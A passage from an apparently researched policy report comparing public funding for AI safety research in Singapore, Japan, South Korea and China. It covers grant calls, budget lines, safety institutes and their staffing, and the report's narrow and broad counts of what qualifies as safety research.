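| Digital Trust Centre, research | December 2023 | 9 | S$2 million | S$18 million | S$2–4 million |
| Digital Trust Centre, innovation | February 2025 | 8 | S$1 million | S$8 million | S$2 million |
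| Total | | 20 | | S$38 million | S$4–6 million |

AI Singapore's smaller calls come closer to the narrow count. In 2023 it offered up to S$300,000 to single researchers and S$800,000 to larger teams for work on AI governance, according to its *AI Governance Research Grant Call*. In 2025 it invited technical researchers to apply with social scientists or humanities scholars. Each joint team could get up to S$1.2 million over three years, with at most S$900,000 for the technical side. One of the four themes in the *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* was "Control of Agents", with alignment and safety as a sub-theme.

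This is the most direct offer of alignment funding in any of these Singaporean calls, and the grants are much larger than CIFAR's Catalyst grants. But alignment was one of four themes, alongside discrimination, copyright and social resilience. Applicants had to address only one, so AI Singapore could have filled the round without funding any alignment work.

Other public money funds work on particular harms. AI Singapore and a South Korean funding agency opened a joint call in 2025 for proposals to improve deepfake detection, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. Singapore's government also supports the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, which develops tools against deepfakes and misinformation. Both would count as AI safety research only under the broad definition.

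The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) pays for visiting professorships that pair local researchers with leading foreign ones. NUS Computing (2026) announced six of these grants in March, including one for He Bingsheng to work with Bo Li of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign on secure and responsible AI agents.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has also tried to influence what other countries' researchers work on. In April 2025 it hosted the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety during its first national AI Research Week. Teo (2026) recalled in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* that Yoshua Bengio and other experts led the meeting, which produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The Consensus, which has no budget of its own, sorts technical safety research into three groups: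 building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them once they are in use.

Singapore's own calls cannot so far be traced to it, mostly because of timing. The Digital Trust Centre ran both of its calls before the conference. AI Singapore's theme on controlling agents looks like a good match for the third group, but AI Singapore announced that call on 15 April 2025, the same month as the conference, and must have drafted it earlier. The resemblance probably comes from a shared concern about AI agents.

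MDDI's announcement of the national AI research plan in January 2026 did not mention the Consensus. Teo mentioned it in her speech the same evening when she described how she met Bengio in Davos, but she did not connect it with the plan. She said that the government was still assessing whether a second meeting was needed. If the Consensus affects Singaporean funding, the effect should appear first in the research centres that the plan will pay for.

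### When the S$50 million ends

The centre's five-year grant began on 1 October 2022 and runs to the end of September 2027, unless the government extends it. Most of the one-year innovation projects it funds should have ended by autumn 2026, and the first three-year research projects reach their limit in December 2026. In November 2026 the Digital Trust Centre still listed the original S$50 million as its funding. A gap in grants to outside teams could therefore begin almost a year before the centre's own grant ends.

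The government evidently intends to keep the centre. Its *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan*, which covers 2026 to 2030, makes the centre a common platform to "develop, test, and translate technologies for safe and trustworthy AI". The plan does not specify the centre's funding. It allocates S$1.2 billion to digital research, but that money must also pay for quantum computing, cybersecurity and other AI research. It also reserves S$5 billion for new needs, so the government could renew the grant at a higher level without changing the overall budget.

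The national AI research plan may be a larger source of funding. It is worth over S$1 billion from 2025 to 2030, according to MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). The money comes from both the current five-year research budget and the previous one (Lee, *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*, 2026), so adding it to the S$1.2 billion would probably count some of it twice.

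The plan has three areas: fundamental research, applied research and talent. Responsible AI is one of four priorities within fundamental research, and MDDI has not set a share of the money for it. An equal split at both levels would give responsible AI about S$83 million over five years, more than the Digital Trust Centre's whole grant, but the government need not divide the money equally, and applied research could easily take more than a third.

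Responsible AI covers safeguards against AI risks and the protection of AI systems from exploitation, according to Mothership (2026), a Singaporean news site. This definition could include research on controlling advanced systems, but a portfolio made up entirely of privacy and fairness research would also fit it. Teo said that public research institutions would host the new research centres, which would work on long-term questions and share their discoveries openly. This is the same hosting model as the Digital Trust Centre's, but with a focus on fundamental questions instead of the company partnerships that the centre's last call required.

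The 2030 plan also includes an AI Security Programme, which covers AI as a target, a tool and a threat. Research on AI as a target would protect AI systems from attack. Work on AI as a tool, such as faster detection of intrusions, belongs in neither the narrow nor the broad count. The government has not published the programme's budget, so its funding cannot yet be assigned to either count.

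## Japan: an institute budget built from supplementary money

Japan's largest identifiable sum for AI safety research goes to a public body, the Japan AI Safety Institute, to hire staff and buy research. This approach depends on hiring, but the government has relied on supplementary budgets to fund the institute, and good researchers are unlikely to change jobs for a salary that may stop after a year. The institute's allocation rose from ¥380 million in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget to ¥8.8 billion in the fiscal 2025 one, yet it had only 31 staff in April 2026, just after fiscal 2025 ended.

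### A secretariat inside another agency

The institute is a small secretariat inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. According to a presentation by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), 12 ministries and agencies take part in its work, along with IPA and four national research bodies: the industrial laboratory AIST, the communications laboratory NICT, the science institute RIKEN and the National Institute of Informatics. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, leads a council that reviews the government's policy on AI safety. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, who is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo, chairs a committee that reviews the institute's projects.

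The headcount of 31 includes people who also hold posts at IPA or RIKEN. Borrowing staff and premises let the government open the institute only two months after the prime minister ordered it, but the arrangement has been awkward to run. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information rules. It reports that many layers of governance make it difficult to respond quickly, and that limits on civil servants' pay make it harder to recruit AI specialists.

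The institute's main products so far are guides for companies on subjects such as how to evaluate and red-team AI systems. It also released a free testing tool in September 2025. Its definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency, so its work as a whole fits the broad count better than the narrow one.

### From the Cabinet Office to a contractor

The ¥8.8 billion passes through several bodies before it funds any research. METI's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進*, a January 2026 plan for strengthening the institute, sets out the route for part of the money. The Cabinet Office transfers it to METI, which passes it to IPA as an operating grant, and IPA signs contracts with private companies and other organisations. The Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a set of slides on the institute and a possible AI summit in Japan, gives 30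 January 2026 as the scheduled date of the first transfer. The Cabinet Office, METI and IPA could each report the same money as their own AI safety funding.

The plan has two parts. In the first, the institute and its contractors study the security problems of AI agents, write guidance on developing and using them, and build a tool to check agents for their particular risks. The likely users include hospitals and robot makers. The second part covers benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests. Contractors write one set of questions and answers for training AI models, a similar set for testing them, and a program that runs the tests. The categories include bias and misinformation, security, agents, robots, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

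METI's targets are modest for a programme of this size:

- one guide on AI agents;
- one tool that evaluates their risks;
- three published datasets for training and testing;
- one published evaluation program;
- a proposed scheme for certifying AI systems.

The schedule runs from January 2026 to March 2027 and starts with contracts and paperwork. METI gives no amounts for the individual items and names no contractors, so the money remains a commitment until IPA signs a contract with a company.

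The funding comes from BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme for turning research into products and economic value, and METI's stated aim for the plan is to raise private investment in AI. Nearly everything on the list helps people test AI systems or use them safely, so it would be harsh to classify this as industrial funding, though a strict reading of the OECD's rule about a funder's primary objective could do so. The aim does affect what the institute buys, because companies that want to use AI agents need guidance and a certificate more than they need research on whether a very capable model could escape its developer's control.

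A second plan from the same month, METI's *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (2026), covers the safety of AI in robots and similar products. The Cabinet Office says that some of the institute's ¥8.8 billion will fund research on robots that work alongside people, which AIST, a national laboratory, will do under contract.

### What "making AI trustworthy" includes

The Cabinet Office sorts AI spending under four headings: using AI, creating it, making it trustworthy and working alongside it. Its one-page summary of the fiscal 2026 initial budget, *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, lists ¥1.1 billion for trustworthiness out of a total of ¥502.7 billion, or about 0.2 per cent. A new METI project to develop AI models for robots and other machines accounts for ¥387.3 billion of the total. Without it, the trustworthiness share would be about 1 per cent.

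The summary names two items under the heading. The education ministry gets about ¥0.8 billion, which goes to the National Institute of Informatics for research on the transparency and reliability of generative AI models. The Cabinet Office gets about ¥0.1 billion for studies under Japan's 2025 AI law, such as inquiries into AI uses that violate people's rights. The AI Safety Institute is not among the named items, and the unnamed ones come to only about ¥0.2 billion. IPA may use its ordinary operating grant to pay some of the people it lends to the AI Safety Institute, but a summary of AI projects wouldn't show that.

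The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided far more money. The Cabinet Office's *経済対策におけるＡＩ施策について（令和７年度 補正予算）* lists ¥438.0 billion for AI, of which ¥24.0 billion, about 5.5 per cent, was for six items under the heading of trustworthiness.

| Item | Ministry | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening the AI Safety Institute | Cabinet Office | Part of a ¥34.1 billion line |
| Safety rules for robots and other physical AI | Cabinet Office and METI | Part of the same ¥34.1 billion line |
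| AI rules, technology and training in South-East Asia | Internal Affairs | Part of ¥8.05 billion |
| Transparency and reliability of generative models | Education | ¥4.69 billion |
| Technology against false information online | Internal Affairs | Part of ¥2.4 billion |
| Promoting the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of international AI principles | Foreign Affairs | ¥0.04 billion |

Only two of the six items have exact amounts. The ¥34.1 billion line also pays for projects under other headings, including AI trials at regional banks and shipbuilding robots, so not all of it can be credited to the institute. If the Cabinet Office counted the South-East Asia and false-information lines in full, subtracting them from the total leaves ¥8.8 billion for the first two items together. The Cabinet Office reports the same sum for strengthening the institute, so that figure very probably includes the physical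 AI work as well.

Much of the ¥24.0 billion would fall outside the narrow count. Detecting false information belongs in the broad count, and support for other countries' AI rules is mostly diplomacy and training. That leaves up to ¥13.5 billion for the AI Safety Institute, robot safety and the National Institute of Informatics, only part of which is for evaluating or aligning advanced models.

Year-on-year comparisons of these headings can also mislead. The Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）* lists ¥0.6 billion of the fiscal 2025 initial budget under an AI safety and security heading that the government has since replaced. The apparent rise to ¥1.1 billion could be partly due to items moving between headings.

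### Why one-off money makes hiring hard

The government originally considered paying for some of this work through the regular budget. The Cabinet Office's summary of the fiscal 2026 budget requests, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, included a new line of ¥680 million for work by the institute and its partners on the security of AI agents. The table compares the requests with what each line received.

| Line | Request for fiscal 2026 | Initial budget for fiscal 2026 | Supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 |
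|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | ¥0.68 billion | No named item | ¥8.8 billion, including robot safety |
| Transparency of generative models | ¥2.79 billion | About ¥0.8 billion | ¥4.69 billion |
| Studies under the AI law | ¥0.5 billion | About ¥0.1 billion | No named item |

The first two lines got much more money than the ministries had asked for, but most of it came as a supplement. This meant the institute could start work on AI agents in January 2026 without waiting for the new fiscal year. METI describes the plan as bringing the institute's expansion forward.

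However, a supplement doesn't create a permanent budget. At an assumed ¥15 million a year each, including overheads, sixty specialists would cost ¥900 million a year. The ¥8.8 billion could pay for them for almost a decade if IPA were free to save it. But METI's plan ends in March 2027, and a permanent payroll of that size would use up most of the ¥1.1 billion that the whole trustworthiness heading got in the initial budget, so IPA can't safely offer long contracts. It can much more easily buy datasets, software and studies, which have a price and a delivery date, so the money tends to go to contractors.

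Contractors can do good work, but they keep much of the experience they gain. The Cabinet Office gives the example of a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful information. The institute paid NEC, a Japanese technology company, and others to develop the tool, then published it under its own name.

The government could add a new supplement every year, and other fields also depend on repeated supplements. *FY2026 Budget Approved* (2026), an article from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, reports that the initial budget for Japan's main research grants rose by only ¥200 million over the five years of the previous national science plan, even though the government kept adding supplements. A university can manage a run of supplements fairly well because it already has permanent staff, but a new institute with 31 people has much less existing capacity to rely on.

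### The Cabinet Office's own assessment

In *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, a draft plan for strengthening the institute dated 7 April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office concluded that a shortage of staff and money had left the institute producing only safety guides for companies, unable to build its own evaluation tools or test AI models itself. The institute was not checking models for hidden backdoors or for deliberate attempts to influence people's opinions. It was also supposed to draw on the knowledge of the national laboratories, but it only used results they had already produced.

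The same document compares the institute with those in the UK and US. The UK institute had about 200 staff, including 90 specialists, and started with £100 million, which the Cabinet Office converts to about ¥20 billion. At that rate, Japan's ¥380 million was worth £1.9 million and its ¥8.8 billion about £44 million. The US figures are less certain. The Cabinet Office gives about 30 staff, based on 2024 information, while the Japanese institute's own report gives about 60. South Korea's institute had much less money and computing power than Japan's and only six people doing technical evaluation, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), a South Korean news report.

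In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff at the institute, on a par with the UK. The same day, a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed 60 as a first step. The government's draft AI plan had already called for doubling the staff "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The Cabinet Office's April 2026 roadmap plans for 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but sets no date for reaching 200.

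Some of the new staff are to come from other ministries. The Cabinet Office was trying to arrange for 13 officials to join between April and July 2026, for one or two years each. Three would handle administration, one would deal with foreign institutes, and five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification for fields such as health care and finance. Only three would work on AI security and national defence, and the last would survey how people misuse AI. These officials could free the institute's researchers from paperwork. But even if all 13 came and nobody left, the institute would have 44 staff, 16 short of 60. It would also have to train new people every year or two as the secondments ended.

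The party committee also proposed fixes that are harder to make. It wanted the institute to be able to pay specialists more than civil servants earn, and METI and IPA were to adjust the pay rules. It also asked the Cabinet Office and METI to provide stable operating grants. That would make the Cabinet Office jointly responsible for the institute, which requires a change in the law. Officials planned to consider both proposals by the end of spring 2026. They also wanted to use Japan's security clearance system to protect sensitive information at the institute.

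If the staff arrive, the institute's work should come closer to fitting the narrow count. It plans to build its own test environment and then evaluate whether leading AI models can help people make chemical or biological weapons, among other misuses. It hopes to start with new models from companies that have signed cooperation agreements with it, as Anthropic did in October 2025. The institute already has some experience from leading part of the joint testing among national AI safety institutes.

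The Cabinet Office describes its goal as a mixture of three foreign approaches. Britain and the United States build up evaluation skills within government, the EU relies on rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea make more use of open tools and research communities. Japan wants companies and public bodies to write benchmarks together while the government keeps the ability to run them. This seems a sensible way for a small institute to get help, as long as companies don't write the tests for their own products. The weakest part of the plan is the government's own capacity, since benchmarks are useless without skilled people to run them and judge the results.

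### After the roadmap

By July 2026 the institute had reorganised its six teams into three, including one for evaluation and research. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which the Cabinet Office published that month in provisional translation, calls for the government to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute. It directs ministries to recruit technical experts and prepare places to test AI models, and assigns the institute to assess models' cyberattack and cyber defence abilities. But the item on the institute includes no staff target, funding amount or change to the law.

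The budget request for fiscal 2027 isn't much clearer. The Cabinet Office's *令和９年度予算概算要求の概要* (2026), from August, includes a request for ¥100.9 billion for "vertical AI" (AI built for a particular industry or public service) and for technology that many fields need, such as safety and risk evaluation of highly capable AI. The request is in the same part of the budget as BRIDGE, which paid for the institute's last two expansions, so the institute could well get a share. But the Cabinet Office hasn't set one, and the science section of its request has no separate line for the institute. METI may be making its own request, since it oversees IPA.

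The Cabinet Office also wants to raise its own budget for AI studies from ¥91 million to ¥449 million. Some of the money would pay for reviewing the AI law and preparing an international AI summit in Japan, so very little would probably fund safety research.

### The National Institute of Informatics and open competition

The education ministry funds the second large programme, in which the National Institute of Informatics studies how to make generative AI models transparent and reliable. The fiscal 2026 initial budget provides about ¥0.8 billion and the fiscal 2025 supplement another ¥4.7 billion, so about 85 per cent of the ¥5.5 billion total is one-off money. The government chose both the topic and the laboratory, so this is government-directed research.

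According to JST, the programme has three strands: building models for research, studying transparency, reliability and social acceptance, and making models more advanced. Combining the first two makes sense because researchers who want to know why a model gives a certain answer need access to its training data and inner workings, which companies often keep secret. The third strand looks more like ordinary product development. The ministry hasn't published how the money is split, but an equal split would give the transparency strand about ¥1.8 billion over the two budgets. Under the primary-objective rule, all ¥5.5 billion would count as safety funding in the broad sense.

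Under the programme, the informatics institute also made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, which the AI Safety Institute then shared with other countries under its own name. The Cabinet Office mentions this as a sign of the AI Safety Institute's weakness, but sharing existing work is a reasonable job for a body with 31 staff.

Japan has also used open competition for safety work. A BRIDGE plan published by the Cabinet Office gave METI money from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget for AI safety research through NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial technology. NEDO was to issue an open call for contractors, who could hire universities, national laboratories or other companies as subcontractors. The work covered methods for evaluating and managing AI safety, devices that extend people's abilities, and proposals for international standards. METI had already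 defined the work, so the competition was less open than the one for Canada's CIFAR grants. A separate Cabinet Office plan in the same budget paid for the AI Safety Institute to follow policy and technical developments abroad and devise evaluation methods.

Researchers can propose their own projects through Kakenhi, the national grants for research in any field. Kakenhi had ¥247.9 billion in the fiscal 2026 initial budget, but none of it is reserved for AI safety, so alignment proposals must compete with those from every other field. If 0.1% went to AI safety, that would be almost ¥250 million a year, about two-thirds of what the AI Safety Institute got in the fiscal 2024 supplement. The education ministry planned to ask for ¥455.2 billion for Kakenhi in fiscal 2027, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Education Min. Eyes Record 8.7 T. Yen in FY ’27 Budget* (2026). An increase of that size could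 matter more to a university researcher with an original idea about alignment than the institute's whole budget, which mostly pays for work that officials have already specified.

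## South Korea: an institute inside a national laboratory

South Korea's AI safety institute is a unit of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state-funded laboratory. ETRI provides the core staff, and the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also runs the country's main AI programmes, oversees the work. Japan's institute is also part of another body, but its parent agency signs contracts with companies, while ETRI does its own research. Being part of ETRI gave the South Korean institute offices, a payroll and experienced researchers from the first day. It also makes the institute's budget hard to find, because the money is part of larger accounts. The ministry also funds separate safety research projects on topics its officials choose.

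### Inside ETRI

Officials visited the British, American and Japanese institutes before settling on the design, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. Their October 2024 plan gave the institute divisions for safety policy, evaluation and technology. One goal was to help Korean companies make their AI safe. The institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul.

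The government promulgated the AI Basic Act afterwards, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In the English version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 12 covers the AI Safety Institute and is in the chapter on the bodies that steer AI policy. Companies' duty to ensure safety is in a later chapter. Having its own article probably makes the institute harder to abolish, but the National Assembly must still approve its funding every year.

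ETRI hosts the institute. If it pays some of the institute's salaries or rent out of its general budget, those costs don't appear as AI safety funding, and the institute looks cheaper than it is. The institute's growth probably also depends on ETRI, since it has to compete with the laboratory's other units for staff positions.

The effect on the institute's independence is harder to judge. The institute tests AI systems, its parent laboratory develops them, and the ministry that oversees both spends far more on making Korean AI competitive than on safety. At the opening, the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, promised "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" that would not get in the way of Korean companies abroad. None of this shows that anyone has softened a test result. The institute has no regulatory powers and needs companies to hand over their models voluntarily, so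 it has a practical reason to be friendly. But a damning finding about a leading Korean model would embarrass the ministry, which funds the development of such models as well as the tests.

### Eight people and a plan for thirty

Early criticism was about staffing. Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* linked the shortage of people to the institute's status as an ETRI affiliate. The British institute had about 130 staff at the time and reportedly paid salaries of up to 200 million won a year, roughly US$140,000 at 1,400 won to the dollar.

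| Date | Staff | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 10 from ETRI, plus people on loan from elsewhere | Plan for the opening |
| November 2024 | 8 from ETRI | Actual |
| January 2025 | 18 | Target |
| After 2025 | About 30 | Planned full size |
| September 2026 | 6 | Actual, technical evaluators only |

The figure of six evaluators comes from Edaily, which compared it with 200 in the UK and 34 in the US. The British number probably covers the whole staff, but six is still very few compared with the 90 specialists in the Japanese government's comparison. If the Korean institute reached its planned staff of 30, only one in five of them tests models.

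Pay is a likely obstacle to hiring, judging by the ministry's attempt to recruit AI specialists for a different unit, which builds public AI services. *개발자도 안 뽑히고 사업도 중복* (Seo, 2026) reported that the unit advertised 26 posts, chose 11 people and expected only seven to start. For 23 of the posts, the normal pay ceiling was below 100 million won, while AI developers with more than 12 years' experience earned about 107 million on average. ETRI's employees are not civil servants, so the same ceilings may not apply to the safety institute, but it recruits from the same pool.

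The institute also publishes a quarterly forecast of where AI safety is heading. K-AISI's *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간* (2026) describes the third edition, for which staff extracted keywords from three months of news coverage, mapped the connections between them and measured how central each word was. "Regulation" came first on two measures. "AISI", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute, came first on a third, which captures how often a word forms the bridge between other words. Experts then wrote three scenarios, one driven by regulators, one by industry and one by rivalry between countries.

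The institute took the third result as a sign that bodies like itself connect policy, technical expertise and international cooperation. This reading is generous because the method measures what journalists write about together. The forecasts may well be useful to the ministry, but they fall outside the narrow count.

### A safety budget without a line for the institute

The ministry divided its proposed 2027 AI budget into large industrial projects, top-level AI models, AI services, and an inclusive AI society. Seo's report on the proposal, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (2026), gives no separate amount for safety or for the institute. The proposal included 27.4 billion won (about US$20 million) for AI safety and trust, according to ministry data obtained by Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, and cited in Park's *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026). This money covers safety evaluation,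 red-teaming, work against deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments.

The ministry counted no funding under safety and trust in 2023. The director mentioned a 2025 budget for deepfake countermeasures, on which the institute planned to run safety evaluations, but gave no amount. The 2026 budget was about 20 billion won, calculated from the 2027 proposal, which was 36 per cent higher.

Park's report does not give the institute's share of the 27.4 billion won, so it has to be inferred. If all the institute's funding is in this line, the most it could get in 2027 is 27.4 billion won. Payroll gives a rough minimum. At an assumed 150 million won a person, including overheads, 30 staff would cost 4.5 billion won a year, about a sixth of the line and about a fifth of the 2026 budget. Computing and contracts would add to that. The true figure is probably in the lower half of this range, because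 the institute shares the line with ethics and deepfake projects. Even the whole line would be only about a third of the ¥8.8 billion that Japan gave its institute, at nine won to the yen.

Only the evaluation and red-teaming belong in the narrow count. If the ministry divided the money equally between the four kinds of work that Park lists, those two would get 13.7 billion won in total. The actual split could easily be uneven.

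Lee objected to how little the ministry allocated to safety relative to other AI spending. For 2027, it proposed 6.15 trillion won for AI performance and infrastructure, 224 times the safety line. The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024 and about 141 to 1 in 2026, calculated from Park's growth rates. Much of the jump comes from a single 3.85 trillion won purchase of advanced processors, without which the 2027 ratio would be about 84 to 1. Safety research doesn't obviously need to grow as fast as spending on chips, so the ratio somewhat exaggerates the neglect.

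Edaily also found the institute short of computing power. The ministry plans to buy about 10,000 processors at an average of 385 million won each. One per cent of them would be worth 38.5 billion won, more than the whole safety budget line. Access to a small share of them could therefore do more for the institute's testing than any likely budget increase, provided it had enough people to use them.

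The National Assembly took up the budget in plenary session on 2 December 2026. The next day, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) put the AI total at 9.4 trillion won, the same as in the proposal. The Assembly may have moved money within that total, so the 27.4 billion won remains a proposed amount.

### Research projects on topics the ministry sets

The ministry's second funding channel is the research call. Officials describe the work and set the funding and duration of each project, and an agency runs the competition. The main agencies are IITP, which manages research in information technology, and NIPA, which promotes the IT industry. Most of the research funded this way is government-directed. Kim Don-jung (2026), a professor at Korea University, lists examples from about 190 ministry AI programmes in *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*.

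| Programme in 2026 | Agency | Won per project | Projects | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-running biology laboratories | National Research Foundation | 9 billion | 6 | 3 years |
| Digital copies of industrial sites that run themselves | IITP | 8.8 billion | 4 | 4 years |
| Infrastructure and trials for AI agents | NIPA | 2.3 billion | 8 | 2 years |
| Companies' own ideas for AI products | IITP | 650 million | 14 | 2 years |

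None of Kim's examples is a safety programme. The one on agents comes closest, but it pays for infrastructure that lets agents use tools by themselves and for trials of new services. Under the OECD's primary-objective rule it would count as product development, even if some teams also worked on safeguards.

Park's figures include no named safety projects or winners either, so the safety line is still a commitment that cannot be traced to any laboratory. The ordinary programmes give an idea of scale. A project on the digital-copy model costs 2.2 billion won a year, and one on the agent model about 1.2 billion. The 27.4 billion won could fund roughly 12 of the first kind or 24 of the second at once if none of it went to the institute, so the realistic number of safety projects is smaller.

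Officials generally choose the topic, but in the last programme in the table companies propose their own projects. The ministry evidently can run an open competition. A similar call for safety researchers would cost 9.1 billion won for 14 projects, at 650 million won per project over two years.

Among other items in the 2027 proposal, Seo's budget report mentions AI models specialised for security, and technology that automatically detects and defends against hacking. These use AI to protect other systems, so they belong in neither count. The ministry also plans research on deepfake crime, which fits the broad count, but presents it under regional growth and social problems instead of AI. The 27.4 billion may already include some of that money, so adding the two could count it twice.

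### The 24-member consortium

On the day the institute opened, it formed a consortium with 24 companies, universities and research bodies, and the members signed a memorandum of understanding, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*. They agreed to work together on safety frameworks, technology and policy research, including responses to international rules.

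Neither of the newspaper's articles on the agreement mentions a fund. A memorandum can provide funding, as in Canada, where the industry ministry uses one for the National Research Council's share of the safety budget. But Kim Myung-joo said that each member of the South Korean consortium had presented what it could contribute, which suggests that the members bring their own staff and data. The consortium is best counted as zero in a funding total, though it could affect who gets money later, because members will know the institute's needs before other applicants do.

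Kim also wanted the consortium to share solutions so that safety rules would not hold companies back. That is sensible for a group with many companies, but it gives members little reason to work on loss of control, which Kim had listed among the main risks of AI with technical failures and misuse. The consortium probably won't solve a problem without public money if no Korean company expects to lose sales over it.

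### Deadlines and money in the action plan

In February 2026 South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry (2026) published *대한민국 인공지능행동계획*, an action plan for 2026 to 2028 with 99 tasks. Each task consists of recommendations that name a ministry and usually a deadline. Several concern safety, but hardly any of these mention funding.

| Task | Work | Who leads | Deadline | Money |
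|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Security technology, including protection of AI models | Science ministry | End of 2030 | About 3% of the research budget |
| 10 | Measures against failures and misuse of AI agents and robots | Science ministry and privacy commission | End of 2026 | None stated |
| 11 | Red-teaming and a permanent test site for public bodies | National Intelligence Service | Mid-2027 | None stated |
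| 83 | New AI ethics principles | Science ministry | Mid-2026 | None stated |
| 91 | Plan against AI-enabled fraud and sexual deepfakes | Media commission | Mid-2026 | None stated |
| 96 | Guidelines for safe AI in schools | Science ministry | Mid-2026 | None stated |
| 99 | Plan for safety research and continuous evaluation | Science ministry and the institute | End of 2026 | None stated |
| 99 | Safety framework that works alongside foreign rules | The institute | End of 2026 | None stated |

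On a research budget of 10 trillion won, the 3 per cent target would be 300 billion won, about eleven times the 2027 safety line. But the target covers AI, quantum and other advanced security technology together, including quantum-resistant encryption, so the ministry could reach it without funding any project in the narrow count.

Task 99 is closest to the narrow count. It makes the institute responsible for joint research and staff exchanges with its American, British and Japanese counterparts. This is separate from the money South Korea has pledged for international research on AI-made content. Task 11 is also relevant because it includes research on the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI could create. The National Intelligence Service leads that work and must report on its AI activities and budget to the Assembly, but as an intelligence agency it is unlikely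 to publish award notices.

The plan is more specific about resources for capabilities work. It sets a target of at least 50,000 government-procured processors by the end of 2028 and calls for a scheme to allocate them, but reserves none for safety tests. Task 13 is to create a national institute for superintelligence by the end of 2026. The committee argued that small, separate projects in existing laboratories were not enough, and asked the ministry to plan for top researchers, funding, guaranteed independence and changes to the law for the new institute. The same argument would apply to a safety institute with six evaluators inside ETRI, but task 99 does not include a similar request for it.

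Task 99 is unlikely to get new money soon. The ministry and the institute have until the end of December 2026 to finish their plan for safety research and evaluation, and by then the Assembly will have passed the 2027 budget. Without a supplementary budget, any new programme in the plan would have to be funded from the existing budget line for safety or wait until 2028.

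## China: research topics set by the state and state-backed laboratories

In China, government agencies choose research topics, publish them in project guidelines, and let teams compete to do the work. A guideline usually states how many projects the agency will fund, how long they may run and how much each can get. South Korea's science ministry does something similar, but China uses the procedure much more widely, for professors' basic research as well as for large engineering projects. Some cities also use it to fund research alongside a laboratory they support.

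The state's lists of research topics have included alignment since at least January 2024, but with little funding. Network security gets far more. Chinese uses the same word for safety and security, which is partly why people who follow Chinese AI policy closely disagree about whether the state funds much safety research.

### A foundation call, from topic to project

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the country's main funder of basic research, issued a guideline on data science and the frontiers of AI in late 2024. In NSFC's *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024), it offered 35 million yuan, or about US$5 million at seven yuan to the dollar, for 10 to 15 projects lasting two years. Three of the 12 topics came under the heading "AI governance and safety":

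- testing AI agents for security and privacy risks, both when they plan alone and when they work with other agents;
- making models "intrinsically safe and controllable", which covered the causes of their fragility, the function of individual neurons, watermarks that prove who owns a model, and ways to detect and correct abnormal behaviour;
- recognising AI-made content and aligning models with human values, including red-teaming and tests for fairness.

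Applicants had ten days in December to submit. Each needed a senior academic title, which ruled out students and postdoctoral researchers, and could apply under only one topic. The application had to include plans to test the results on Chinese hardware and software and to release them as open source. A host institution had to vouch for the application and, if the foundation approved it, file signed pages with the project plan. The projects were due to start on 1 January 2025, three weeks after the deadline.

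Teams wrote their own titles, goals and budgets, and didn't have to cover everything in a topic. A team could therefore win money under the third safety topic for a deepfake detector and do no alignment research. If the foundation divided the money evenly among the 12 topics, the three safety topics got 8.75 million yuan, but how much of that went to alignment depends on which applications won. Identifying those applications requires tracing the grant numbers that researchers list in their papers.

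In an earlier, more focused and much smaller call, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, NSFC planned six one-year projects on generative AI starting in March 2024. Each would receive 500,000 yuan (about US$70,000), roughly the size of one of CIFAR's first Catalyst grants. One of the six topics was aligning large models with values and safety requirements, using methods that generalise well and withstand attacks. Another was automatic evaluation, with criteria including harmlessness, accuracy, usefulness and the ability to handle long documents.

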